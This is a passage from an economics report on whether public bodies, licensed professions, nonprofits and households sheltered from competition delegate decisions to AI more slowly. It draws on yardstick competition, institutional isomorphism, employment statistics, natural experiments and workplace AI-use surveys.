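A funder can put pressure on a sheltered body by comparing its costs with those of other bodies, even if wages and tax revenue don't change. A regulated monopoly usually has little reason to cut costs. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes basing the price each firm receives on the costs of identical firms. A firm then keeps whatever it saves and can't raise its price by spending more. In equilibrium, every firm makes all the cost reductions that are socially worthwhile. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, uses a very similar scheme, paying hospitals a set amount for each type of case.

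Suppose three hospitals each perform hip replacements at a cost of £10,000 per operation, and the funder pays each hospital the average cost of the other two. The first hands its scheduling and discharge decisions to AI and brings its cost down to £8,000. It still receives £10,000, but the other two now receive £9,000 per operation and lose £1,000 on each one. When the second hospital does the same, the third receives £8,000 and loses £2,000. After the third gives in, all of them receive £8,000 and none makes a surplus.

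The third director faced much the same choice as the owner of the translation agency at the start of this report, even though no patient has changed hospital. The director can now refuse only if the funder will cover the loss, which is the soft budget that Kornai described.

Funders can design the comparison to protect human decisions. Shleifer extends the scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. A health ministry could treat a rule that doctors must decide on discharge as one of these differences and pay more to hospitals that have it. Otherwise, those hospitals have to cover the extra cost themselves. The ministry would also need to measure quality, because a patient's chance to argue with the person who decided has some value but appears in the accounts only as a cost.

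### Imitation

Comparison can change an organisation even when no money depends on it. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that organisations in the same field tend to become alike, and that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market as the main cause. They distinguished three processes by which this happens.

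In the coercive process, an organisation changes because a more powerful body expects it to, as when a ministry makes an AI plan a condition of a grant. In the mimetic process, managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that looks successful. In the normative process, members of a profession take the same courses and carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. DiMaggio and Powell linked the strength of these processes to dependence on central resources, vague goals, uncertain technology and professionalisation.

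Many public bodies have all four. A benefit office often depends on a single funder, has conflicting goals, and has no profit figure that its managers could use to judge whether a new system was a good idea. Without a market test, managers can refuse AI safely, but they are also left unsure whether refusing was right. Managers who are unsure tend to copy other organisations, so shelter from competition could make an office more likely to follow fashion.

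Offices can also copy each other's restraint in delegating to AI. If the most respected courts insist that judges write their own rulings, other courts may do the same, and a medical association can teach its members that a doctor has to make the final decision. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, notes that DiMaggio and Powell did not intend to claim that convergence matters more than divergence. Their theory is better at explaining why offices might move together than at predicting whether they will delegate more or less.

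Copying also doesn't always change how the work is done. *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, a review of this research, discusses the claim that organisations separate their formal structure from what they do in practice. An agency might publish an AI strategy and appoint a chief AI officer while its caseworkers decide claims exactly as before. Practice can also change while the formal structure stays the same, as in the benefit office whose officers still signed claims that the software had in effect decided.

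### How to recognise spillover

Firms and public offices might both delegate more to AI simply because it has become cheap and capable, without any pressure passing between the sectors. To show spillover, researchers need evidence that the steps in between happened in the right order.

Wages can carry the pressure to delegate only if automation first raises market pay, public pay follows, and the cost of each case then rises. Offices should delegate more only after that. A good study would compare similar offices with access to the same software, in regions where market pay had risen by different amounts. If offices delegated just as much where pay had stagnated, wages would not be the reason. Offices should, if anything, delegate more slowly where automation had pushed wages down.

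The effect of taxes is harder to isolate, because governments run short of money for many reasons. An ageing population or a war can force a ministry to look for savings, but that pressure doesn't come from competition. It counts as spillover only if revenue lags behind output because income has moved from labour to capital, and the shortfall then leads to cuts. Within the EU, the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital is 29 percentage points in Slovakia and about 7 in the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The same amount of automation adds more than three times as much to the deficit in Slovakia as in Luxembourg. Public bodies in countries with a large gap should therefore come under pressure sooner, unless their governments change the taxes or cut something else.

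A funder's comparison counts as spillover only if the cheaper organisation was responding to competition. It would count if a finance ministry cut a benefit office's budget because competition had led private insurers to automate their claims. The example of the three hospitals might not count. If the first hospital delegated because its director wanted shorter queues, the payment formula spread delegation through a sheltered sector without outside pressure. Dated records of payment rates, and a comparison with hospitals that the formula does not cover, would help to distinguish the two cases.

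Imitation is the hardest of these routes to establish, though it is the easiest to assert. According to *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, many researchers treated growing similarity as the cause of a practice's spread, when it is at most a possible result. A hundred councils could buy the same system without any of them copying another. To establish imitation as the route, researchers would need minutes or interviews showing whom the managers copied, evidence that the organisation they copied was a firm under competitive pressure, and case files showing a change in who decides. A council would meet all three conditions if it followed a competing insurer in adopting claims software and its officers then stopped reading the files.

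## How large the sheltered sectors are in official statistics

Wages, budgets and comparison with other organisations can all put pressure on sheltered bodies to delegate to AI, and this matters more if those bodies employ a third of the workforce than if they employ a twentieth. Statistical offices don't count sheltered workers as a group. The nearest substitutes are separate counts of government employees, licence holders and nonprofit staff, along with estimates of unpaid work at home. These counts overlap. A nurse in a county hospital, for example, is both a government employee and a licence holder.

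### Government

In 2023, governments employed an average of 18.4% of all workers across the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The share was 30.1% in Norway and between 25% and 29% in Sweden, Denmark and Finland, but under 10% in Chile, Japan and Korea.

In some countries most health professionals, teachers and emergency workers are public employees, while in others they work for private or nonprofit organisations within publicly funded systems. A doctor could move from one arrangement to the other and keep the same patients, hours and pay. Norwegian public services are therefore not necessarily three times as large as Japanese ones.

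These figures give slight support to Cowen's expectation that slow sectors will take up a growing share of the economy. Between 2019 and 2023, government employment grew by 1.6% a year and total employment by 1.1%, which raised government's share of employment by 0.3 percentage points. But that period includes the pandemic, and the share fell by 0.9 points in both France and Hungary.

### Licensed workers

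In 2025, 21.6% of US workers held an occupational licence, according to *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The share was 71.3% in healthcare practice, 59.8% in legal occupations and 48.3% in education, but only 6.4% in computing and mathematics. BLS asks people in a monthly household survey whether they hold a professional credential and whether a government issued it. It counts government-issued credentials as licences, which give the holder legal authority to work in an occupation. BLS has no data for October 2025 because of the government shutdown, though the overall share in 2024 was also 21.6%.

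Only about 5% of US workers held an occupational licence in the 1950s, according to *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026), a short study by the think tank R Street.

Healthcare practice, law and education, the most familiar licensed fields, together account for only about 37% of licence holders. BLS's *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses* explains that hairdressers and commercial drivers are also counted. Transport occupations have about 1.9 million licence holders, compared with 1.1 million in legal occupations.

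Some people hold a licence that their job doesn't require, such as a computer technician who is licensed to sell property. According to BLS's *Credentials*, a separate survey of job requirements, 19.1% of civilian workers had jobs that required a licence in 2023. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, but the small gap between their figures suggests that unused licences don't inflate the household figure by much.

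### Nonprofits

BLS counts nonprofit jobs by matching employers' unemployment-insurance records with the tax authority's list of exempt organisations. In 2022, charities and other bodies with 501(c)(3) status provided 12.8 million jobs, or 9.9% of private employment, according to BLS's *Nonprofit Sector Research Data*. BLS leaves out other kinds of exempt organisation and doesn't plan to update the figures until 2029.

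Two-thirds of nonprofit jobs are in health care and social assistance, and another 16% are in education. Hospitals and colleges account for much more of the sector's employment than food banks do. BLS compared the states and found that the nonprofit share of private jobs ranges from 2.8% in Nevada to 25.2% in the District of Columbia.

The household survey gives a lower figure. *For-Profit, Nonprofit, and Government Sector Jobs in 2022* (Gallagher, 2023) reports that 6.5% of all workers, or a little over 10 million people, were in nonprofits. The figure may be lower partly because the survey records only each person's main job.

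### Households

GDP, the standard measure of a country's output, leaves out most household work because, as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis explains, there are no transactions to track. Statisticians could estimate this work from surveys of how people spend their time, but the US has run such surveys annually only since 2003, and many countries have never run a national one. The OECD's *Including unpaid household activities* lists a few exceptions in the international rules: food that a family grows for itself, the housing that owner-occupiers provide for themselves, and the work of paid domestic staff. GDP therefore includes childcare by a paid nanny but not by an unpaid grandparent.

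To value the rest, statisticians first have to decide what counts as work. BEA and its British counterpart, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), both include an activity only if an outsider could have done it for the household. Under this "third person" test, cooking dinner counts as work but watching a film does not.

BEA values the hours of household work at the wage of a general-purpose domestic worker and adds a value for the use of durable goods such as cookers and cars, as described in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (2019). Using this approach, Bridgman (2026) estimates in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* that household production made up 16% of US GDP in 2024, when GDP is extended to include it, and 30% of consumption extended in the same way. The share of consumption is higher because households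 produce only services for consumption, while GDP also includes investment and government services.

*Unpaid Household Work*, a September 2026 report from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, values this work at $5.6 trillion to $6.0 trillion in 2024. That is close to the total of the components in Bridgman's tables, which is about $5.6 trillion. The report's range equals 19% to 20% of ordinary GDP, which is consistent with 16% of extended GDP. On a typical day, 87% of people did some household work, for an average of about 3.7 hours.

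The British figure is far higher. ONS's *Household Satellite Account, UK*, released on 24 November 2026, values unpaid household services at £1.5 trillion in 2024, or 52% of GDP, and provisionally at £1.6 trillion in 2025.

Much of the two-and-a-half-fold gap between the British and American figures seems to come from the method, since Britons probably don't do that much more housework than Americans. ONS values many services at the price a household would have paid for them. When a parent spends fifteen minutes driving a child to school, BEA counts that time at a domestic worker's wage and adds an amount for the car, while ONS starts from the taxi fare for the same distance. Transport alone accounts for £458 billion, nearly a third of the British total. ONS also treats children as receiving unpaid care whenever they are not in school, nursery or another formal setting, while GAO's total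 leaves out time spent watching a child while doing something else.

Even within one country, the estimates depend on the method. They all show that household work is large, but the exact percentage means little. A year earlier, ONS had valued household services at 61% of GDP in 2023, and in that edition the ratio had never dropped much below 60% in the previous decade. Most of the fall to 52% therefore probably comes from ONS changing which goods it deducts as inputs. *Unseen Efforts* (2026) values unpaid care alone in the US at $1 trillion a year, or more than $2.4 trillion at higher wage benchmarks.

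### Removing the double counting

BLS's *Certification and licensing status of the employed by industry* makes it possible to combine the three groups of paid workers. In 2024, 161.3 million people had jobs in the US. Governments employed 21.8 million of them, and BLS counted 34.9 million licence holders. With the 12.8 million nonprofit jobs, the three groups add up to 69.5 million, equal to 43% of all workers.

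That total is too high because it double-counts the 8 million government employees who hold licences (about 36.8% of the government workforce) and every licensed nurse in a nonprofit hospital. The table avoids this by starting with all government employees and adding only people not already counted. The figures are rounded after each calculation.

| Group added | Calculation | People added | Running total | Share of all workers |
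|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government employees | all | 21.8 million | 21.8 million | 13.5% |
| Licensed private employees | 18.9% of 129.6 million | 24.5 million | 46.3 million | 28.7% |
| Licensed self-employed people | 23.9% of 9.9 million | 2.4 million | 48.6 million | 30.2% |
| Unlicensed nonprofit employees | 68% of 12.8 million | 8.7 million | 57.4 million | 35.5% |

The first three rows come directly from the survey. The fourth needs two assumptions, because the 2024 figures don't separate nonprofits from other private employers. One is that nonprofits still accounted for 9.9% of private employment, as in 2022.

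Gallagher found that 34.6% of nonprofit employees had either a licence or a certification in 2022. Private bodies issue certifications, which give no legal authority to do a job. In the workforce as a whole, 2% to 3% of workers have only a certification. If the same is true of nonprofits, perhaps 32% of their employees are licensed and 68% are not.

The result does not depend much on either assumption. The total would be 36.1% of workers if 25% of nonprofit employees held licences, and 34.5% if 45% did. Using the smaller number of nonprofit workers from the household survey gives 34.6%.

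### Whether these workers are sheltered

Roughly 35% of US workers work for government or a nonprofit, or hold an occupational licence. Far fewer of them work for an organisation that could reject a cheaper method and be confident of surviving.

Licences account for most of the difference. About 70% of licence holders are private employees. Their licences don't protect employers such as dental practices and law firms from licensed competitors, and may reserve only some of the tasks in a job for licence holders.

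Nonprofits often have for-profit competitors too. For-profit employers account for 58% of private jobs in US health care and social assistance, where most nonprofit employees work.

During the last long recession, from 2007 to 2010, employment fell by 8.1% in for-profit businesses and rose by 5.5% in nonprofits, according to BLS's *Nonprofit employment in 2022 was 1.4 percent below pre-pandemic level* (2024). This is weak evidence that nonprofit status protects jobs, because the heaviest losses were in industries with few nonprofits, such as construction and manufacturing, while the gains were in health care and social assistance, which people still needed. A fair test would compare nonprofit hospitals with for-profit ones. Nonprofit status did not protect jobs in the pandemic, when nonprofit employment fell by 4.5% between 2019 and 2020.

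The number of government employees is a better guide to shelter from competition, though it has errors in both directions. It includes staff at public hospitals and state universities, which may have to compete for patients and students. It leaves out contractors who deliver public services. This is right for counting sheltered workers, because a contractor can lose the work to a cheaper bidder. But it means the count misses some public decisions made under competitive pressure, such as those of a company that assesses disability claims for a ministry.

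A strict estimate would include only public administration, which covers the courts, regulators, tax offices and police. It employs 8.1 million people in the US, or 5.0% of workers. These institutions have almost no market rivals, though their budgets can still shrink. The generous estimate is the 35% from the table, which counts anyone with a licence or a nonprofit employer as sheltered.

The share who work for government in any role, 13.5%, may be the most useful single figure. Nearly half of these workers are in education and health, mostly education. State and local governments provide 76% of all US jobs in education, so most state schools face limited competition from private ones. In health care and social assistance, the government share of jobs is 9%.

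None of these estimates includes household production. Adding it at its US value raises the strict estimate from 5% to about 20% of the extended economy and the generous one from 35% to about 45%, assuming sheltered employees produce as much on average as other workers. Under the strict definition, most sheltered work would then take place at home.

Cowen estimated that slow sectors make up 40% to 50% of US output. Employment figures suggest a smaller share. Education and health services, including for-profit hospitals, employ 23% of workers. Public administration, the rest of government and nonprofits in other industries bring the total to about 31%. To reach Cowen's range, these sectors would have to produce 25% to 60% more per worker than the economy as a whole. Yet in 2022 median full-time pay in both government and nonprofits was only about 15% higher than in for-profit businesses. Pay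 is an imperfect guide to output, and Cowen may have had total spending in mind, which would include drugs and equipment. But 40% to 50% looks too high as a share of employment.

### Jobs and decisions

A judge and a courthouse cleaner each add one worker to these totals, although only the judge decides cases. The share of jobs in sheltered sectors can therefore differ greatly from the share of consequential decisions made there.

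The share of decisions could easily be larger, because courts and regulators employ few people, but one appeal ruling can settle thousands of later cases and one safety standard applies to every factory in an industry. But many decisions that change people's lives are made in the market sector, even under the generous definition. Banks decide who gets a mortgage, private employers decide whom to hire, and AI companies decide which systems to release.

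Household statistics have a different problem because they use the third-person test, which counts only activities that a family could hand to someone else. Driving a child to hospital counts because a taxi driver could do it, but deciding whether the child should have an operation probably doesn't, since few parents would consider hiring someone to decide for them. Even if statisticians did include the decision, they would value an hour spent on it at a domestic worker's hourly wage.

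To estimate the share of decisions, researchers would need to know how many decisions of each type an institution makes, how much depends on them, and whether a person or a system in effect makes them. Employment figures can't show whether a person or a system decides, because a benefit office that hands its decisions to software but keeps all its staff still adds the same number of workers to the 5% in public administration.

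## What natural experiments show about competition and new technology

Economists use natural experiments to test whether shelter from competition changes how organisations work. In these, a law or a political accident changes the competition that some organisations face and leaves similar ones alone. Employment figures show only how many people work in sheltered organisations, and comparing a tax office with an insurer can't isolate the effect of shelter because the two differ in so many other ways. The experiments below concern factories, computers, management and medical records, and all predate generative AI. They test whether shelter slows change in general, not whether it keeps people in charge of decisions.

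### Protection from takeover

In the 1980s, managers of large US companies who let profits fall risked a hostile takeover, in which an outside buyer acquires the company against their wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed business combination laws that made this harder. A buyer who took a large stake without the board's prior approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Buyers often needed those sales to finance the purchase, so the laws gave managers a near-veto over takeovers.

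Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study how managers behave when they have less to fear. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, a New York factory owned by a Delaware company gained protection and one owned by a California company did not, although both faced the same local economy. They compared changes at such factories, using 224,188 annual records of individual factories from 1976 to 1995.

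Protected managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. The annual closure rate fell by about 2 percentage points from roughly 9%, and the opening rate fell by about the same amount from roughly 6.5%. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for office staff. Return on capital fell by nearly one percentage point, and a typical plant dropped slightly more than one percentile in its industry's productivity ranking. Spending on equipment in existing plants did not change. The managers seemed to want the quiet life that Hicks had described, and to avoid the effort of closing or opening plants.

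Another result was that employment in head offices and other administrative sites rose by around 10%, though the estimate is imprecise. Managers with less to fear apparently kept more office staff and paid them better. This is relevant to AI because much of what AI now does is office work.

These laws sheltered the managers' jobs, but the companies still had to find customers. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* reports that after the laws passed, performance dropped significantly only in industries with little competition, which were also the only ones where wages, input costs and overheads rose. In competitive industries, the need to keep customers was apparently enough to discipline managers. A benefit office faces neither rivals nor takeovers, so by this reasoning its managers have even more room for a quiet life, unless their funder watches them closely.

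The main doubt is whether the laws protected anyone. Company boards already had a stronger defence, the poison pill, which dilutes a hostile buyer's stake by issuing rights to all the other shareholders. A Delaware court approved it in 1985, and a board can usually adopt one within a day. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, found that the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially once they accounted for court rulings, other state laws and companies' existing defences.

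Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, also identifies a problem with the usual statistical method. Because states acted in different years, the method compares newly protected companies with ones that were already protected. Suppose a law cuts plant closures by one point in its first year and by another point each year after. In 1990, closures fall by one point both at companies protected since 1989 and at companies protected since 1985, so the comparison shows no effect. With other patterns, it can show an effect in the wrong direction.

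When Baker removed previously protected companies from the comparison group, the business combination laws had almost no visible effect on seven accounting measures, including profitability, investment and debt. Baker did not rerun the plant-level analysis, so the findings on closures and openings could still be right. But if the laws barely changed the threat of takeover, they are unlikely to have changed managers' behaviour. The takeover studies are therefore weak evidence that shelter slows change.

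### New competition from imports

European manufacturing provides a more direct test of how competition affects technology. Europe had limited textile and clothing imports since the 1950s, but its quotas were much tighter for some products than for others. They covered 77% of cotton fabric products and 2% of wool ones. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and the quotas ended in two steps, in 2002 and 2005. Imports of the affected products from China rose by 240% on average. Cotton mills therefore faced far more new competition than wool mills, and the difference was probably due to the two industries' bargaining power half a century earlier.

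Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, used this episode in a larger study of 12 European countries. Across 22,957 manufacturing plants, a rise of 10 percentage points in China's share of imports went with 3.6% more computers per worker over five years. Among textile and clothing plants, the estimate based on the quotas was about 20%.

Plants with few computers also lost more jobs. The estimates imply that the same 10-point rise reduced jobs by about 3.8% at a plant with no computers and by almost nothing at a plant with one computer per worker. This selection effect accounted for little of the overall change in computers per worker. Bloom and colleagues break down the growth between 2000 and 2007 as follows.

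| Source of growth | Share of total growth |
|---|---|
| Surviving plants exposed to Chinese competition used more computers per worker | 9.8% |
| Jobs moved towards plants with more computers | 3.0% |
| Plants with fewer computers closed | 0.6% |
| Everything else | about 86.5% |

When competition changed the use of computers, it did so mostly by changing how surviving plants behaved. Plant closures accounted for less than a twentieth of the effect. If AI spreads the same way, few firms will have to fail before the rest start delegating to it, because managers can see the threat coming.

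The last row of the table matters more for sheltered sectors because it shows that most of the growth in computer use was unrelated to Chinese imports. The share attributed to China rises to about 32% when the calculation includes firms that moved part of their production there, and the quota-based estimates would raise it further. But plants that faced little Chinese competition bought computers too. Some of them had European rivals, so their behaviour doesn't show what a fully sheltered plant would have done, but it suggests that a cheap and useful technology can spread widely without a sudden increase in competition.

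The study also reported that exposed firms applied for more patents, but Campbell and Mau (2020) cast doubt on this result in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*. Many firms had no patents in a given year, so the original researchers added one to every count before calculating growth. Recorded patents per textile firm fell by 94% between 2000 and 2005 in both the exposed and the less exposed group, largely because many recent applications were still pending. The exposed firms had fewer patents to begin with, so adding one made their count fall by only 39%, against 63% for the others, and this difference made them look more inventive. When Campbell and Mau corrected coding errors in a check that should have avoided this problem, the link between Chinese competition and patents disappeared or turned negative.

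Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021), in *A reply to Campbell and Mau*, answer that the criticism concerns only one of their nine results. The finding on computers is not in dispute, but its data start in 2000, so they can't show whether the exposed plants were already computerising faster before China joined the World Trade Organization.

Computers per worker is also an ambiguous measure, because it rises when a plant dismisses workers, even if the plant buys no computers. When Bloom and colleagues adjusted for changes in employment, the quota-based estimate fell from about 20% to about 7% and was only borderline significant. Imports caused some of the job losses, so this adjustment may remove part of the real effect. Still, much of the apparent increase in technology at the textile plants may reflect staff cuts.

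### Competition between public hospitals

English public hospitals are more like courts and state schools than factories are, since taxes pay for them and central government decides which of them open and close. Governments rarely close a hospital where they expect a tight election. Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*, realised that this leaves some areas with more hospitals than others for reasons unrelated to how well the hospitals are managed. Microeconomic Insights' *Healthcare*, a summary of the research, describes the extra hospitals as an additional dose of competition for those areas.

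Bloom and colleagues scored management at about a hundred hospitals with a survey method they had first used on manufacturing firms. In a 2010 version of the study, they estimated that one more rival hospital nearby raised the management score by a third of a standard deviation and cut deaths among emergency heart-attack patients by 10.7%. In a hospital where 150 of every 1,000 such patients died, that would mean about 16 fewer deaths per 1,000.

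Tax funding therefore doesn't always shelter an organisation from rivals. A hospital that is in no danger of closing may still care about losing patients to one in the next town, particularly if its income depends on how many it treats. The National Elf Service, a website that summarises health research, points out that this works only if patients can judge the quality of hospitals and choose between them. The result probably doesn't apply to benefit offices, because people can't choose which one handles their claim. It is more relevant to schools and universities.

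The study's weak point is its assumption that politics affects hospitals only through their number. A government that keeps a hospital open to win votes might also give the area more money or send it better managers. The estimated effect of competition would then include the effect of that money or those managers. The study also measured management practices rather than technology, and a well-managed hospital could use AI more boldly or more carefully than a badly managed one.

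### Adoption driven by a payer

U.S. hospitals had competed for patients for decades, but Ashish Jha and colleagues reported in *A Progress Report on Electronic Health Records in U.S. Hospitals* (2010) that only 11.9% had even a basic electronic record system in 2009. Competition had not been enough to make most hospitals replace their paper files. An electronic system is expensive for the hospital, while much of the benefit goes to patients, insurers and other doctors.

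Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the federal government began in 2011 to pay hospitals that could show they were using electronic records in specified ways. It later reduced Medicare payments to hospitals that were not. General acute-care hospitals were eligible for the incentive payments, but psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals generally were not, so researchers could use them as a comparison group.

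*HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) used national hospital surveys from 2008 to 2015 to compare hospitals that were eligible for the act's payments with hospitals that were not. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual rise went from 0.1 points to 3.3. The annual rise therefore grew by about 8 points more among eligible hospitals. Five years at their new pace would add 71 points, enough to take a technology from rare to normal.

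The two groups of hospitals do different work, which is the main reason to be cautious about the comparison. Software companies may have built their products for general hospitals first, in which case the ineligible hospitals would have lagged even if there had been no subsidies. General hospitals were also adopting faster before 2011. But the change in pace was large and came when the payments started, so the subsidies very probably explain much of it.

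The 2010 report by Jha and colleagues also allows a rough comparison by ownership. In 2009, public hospitals were less likely than private ones to have electronic records, as one would expect if shelter slows adoption. However, small and rural hospitals were also behind, and many US public hospitals are both small and rural. A county hospital with 25 beds may have kept its paper files because it couldn't afford to replace them, rather than because it had slack. A fair test would follow public, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals of similar size in the same city.

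### How far the lessons reach

People often conclude from this kind of evidence that shelter from competition slows the adoption of new technology, and that a funder can undo the delay within a few years.

Shelter from competition probably delays the adoption of new technology, but the case for this is weaker than it sounds, and none of these studies gives a reliable figure for the delay. The takeover studies may rely on laws that had little effect. The best evidence, from European factories, shows competition speeding up a change that was happening anyway. American hospitals also show that organisations with many rivals can ignore a technology for years if adopting it doesn't pay.

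The case for the second lesson is stronger, though it rests mainly on a single programme. HITECH applied to hospitals that already had competitors, and it offered a lot of money for something the government could define and check. A finance ministry that wants a benefit office to use AI is more likely to expect savings than to offer a subsidy. But the office has only one funder and can't replace a lost grant by attracting more customers, so it may be easier to push than a hospital was.

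Neither lesson applies directly to delegation. Electronic records and most of the computers in European factories helped people do their work, so fast adoption in these studies is poor evidence that delegation will be fast.

Slow adoption of new technology is equally poor evidence that delegation to AI will be slow. A hospital that installs electronic records has to buy equipment, retrain every nurse and endure months of disruption, whereas approving an AI system's recommendation reduces a caseworker's work.

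Funders may also influence delegation to AI differently from how they influenced the adoption of electronic records. The US government could pay hospitals to use electronic records because auditors can verify that they do. A ministry is unlikely to pay its offices to let software make their decisions. It would more probably set a target for speed, and an office could then delegate most of its judgement to software without being asked to. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how often officials overrule the software before and after the target takes effect.

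## What surveys show about AI use in sheltered workplaces

Surveys of workers test the shelter hypothesis more directly than studies of factories and hospitals done before generative AI. If sheltered organisations are slow to adopt AI, as Cowen predicted, government staff should use it less than staff in private firms.

In the last quarter of 2025, the polling company Gallup asked US employees how often they used AI at work. In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis compares the answers of public and private employees.

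| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use AI frequently (at least a few times a week) | 21% | 25% |
| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |
| Use AI frequently, among those whose managers support it | 65% | 80% |
| Use AI frequently, among those whose managers give little support | 37% | 44% |

Government staff were slightly more likely than private-sector staff to use AI at all, but less likely to use it every week. The share of public employees who had used AI was 17% in mid-2023 and more than doubled over the next two and a half years, although their organisations could have survived without it.

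The gaps in the first two rows are too small to be strong evidence of a difference. Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that 26% of all US employees used AI frequently in the same quarter, which is higher than both the public and the private figure. An average can't be higher than both of its parts, so the comparison by employer must leave some workers out or weight them differently.

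The other three rows probably cover only people whose organisations have adopted AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that just 26% of all employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI in August 2026, the newest survey in the series. By then 53% of employees used AI and 32% used it frequently, but these figures are for the whole workforce, so they don't show whether AI use in government has kept up.

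### More desk work in government

Comparing all public employees with all private ones makes government's AI use look higher, relative to the private sector's, than it would if the comparison covered only similar jobs. AI is most useful in desk jobs, and a larger share of private employees work in places like shops and warehouses. Kemp finds that 66% of people in jobs they could do remotely use AI, compared with 32% of people in other jobs. The figures for frequent use are 40% and 17%.

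Suppose that 45% of government jobs and 35% of private jobs are desk jobs. These shares are invented, but they show how much the mix of jobs can matter. If people in the same kind of job used AI equally whoever employed them, total use would be:

government: 0.45 × 66% + 0.55 × 32% = 47.3%

private firms: 0.35 × 66% + 0.65 × 32% = 43.9%

If government staff used AI as much as people in similar private jobs, government would lead by about 3 points in total use and about 2 in frequent use. It actually led by 2 points in total use and trailed by 4 in frequent use. Under the assumptions of this calculation, government staff were about 1 point behind people in similar private jobs in total use and 6 points behind in frequent use.

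Government therefore seems to lag in frequent AI use, and its larger share of desk work hides part of the lag. Unsupportive managers can't explain all of it, because even among employees with supportive managers, those in the public sector use AI less than those in the private sector. Shelter might explain the rest, but Makridis points out that federal agencies also worked under stricter rules on privacy, security and procurement until recently. A better test would compare people who do the same job for different employers.

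The type of work also matters among offices that have no competitors. The UK Civil Service's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) received answers from 343,961 officials, a response rate of 59%. In the median organisation, 27% said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reports that the share was 57% at the science and technology department, which runs the government's digital service, 22% at the tax and benefits departments, and 6.5% at the Scottish courts service. Taxes fund all of these bodies, so shelter from competition can't explain the nearly ninefold difference.

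### Universities, hospitals and courts

Gallup's figures by industry also fit poorly with a simple version of the prediction. In late 2025, 63% of university employees used AI, about the same as in finance (64%) and professional services (62%). In schools, 56% did. Government, healthcare, and community and social services, where many nonprofits work, were all between 41% and 43%, level with manufacturing. Retail, one of the most competitive industries, came last at 33%. Across these industries, AI use tracks the amount of office work much more closely than the amount of competition.

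The gap is wider for daily use. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI every day, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries, which include universities, schools, government and healthcare, the share was between 8% and 17%. Universities had about as many AI users as finance, but far fewer people there seem to use it every day.

Survey results by industry are a poor guide to professions, because they count both hospital porters and surgeons as healthcare workers. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, surveyed more than a thousand state and local government employees in twelve US states and broke down the results by occupation. Generative AI use was 60% among university faculty and 71% among other higher-education staff. Among judges and other judicial staff, social workers, police and prison officers, it ranged from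 zero to 13%.

Judges and professors both have secure jobs and wide control over how they work, yet they are at opposite ends of this list, so job security alone evidently doesn't make people avoid AI. The low figure for courts fits the earlier argument that people who value making decisions will resist delegating them, but it may rest on very few respondents, since the survey covered about a thousand people across many occupations. The survey is also old, since the Hoover Institution compares its results with private-sector figures from early 2024.

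Neither survey gives separate figures for doctors, practising lawyers or nonprofit staff. The closest figure for healthcare comes from a survey of public employees in four regions by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In that survey, 64% of health workers had used generative AI, compared with 79% of people in education and 49% in social welfare and housing.

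### Staff who start before their employers

Fortune (2026) describes a teacher named Hatzidakis who began using ChatGPT for work before the school district made Google's Gemini its official tool, and then switched to Gemini.

The Turing Institute survey suggests that many public employees have started using AI without waiting for their employers. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 people in March 2025 and published the results in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* in November 2026.

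| Region | Respondents | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | just over 50% |
| United States | 950 | 70% | 32% |
| EU (seven countries) | 568 | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 999 | 55% | 36% |

The gap between individual use and organisational adoption was widest in European education, where 86% of respondents used some kind of AI but 22% said their organisation had adopted it.

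These figures almost certainly overstate AI use. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and its users are probably more comfortable with technology than most people. They asked every question in English and did not weight the answers to match the workforce. In the EU sample, 41% of respondents were under 30, the age group that uses AI most. Nine months later, Gallup, which recruits its panel by random sampling, found that only 43% of US public employees used any kind of AI, compared with 70% using generative AI in the Prolific survey. Part of this difference arises because Esnaashari and colleagues also counted people who had tried AI and given it up.

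The gap between staff and employers is more believable than the levels, because Gallup finds one too. In its survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026, 50% used AI and 41% said their organisation had integrated it. By August the figures were 53% and 49%, so employers were catching up. But some of the gap may be ignorance, since about one in five employees in Gallup's surveys don't know whether their organisation has integrated AI. A caseworker, for example, could easily be unaware of a system the ministry bought for another team.

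### Why other reports find governments behind

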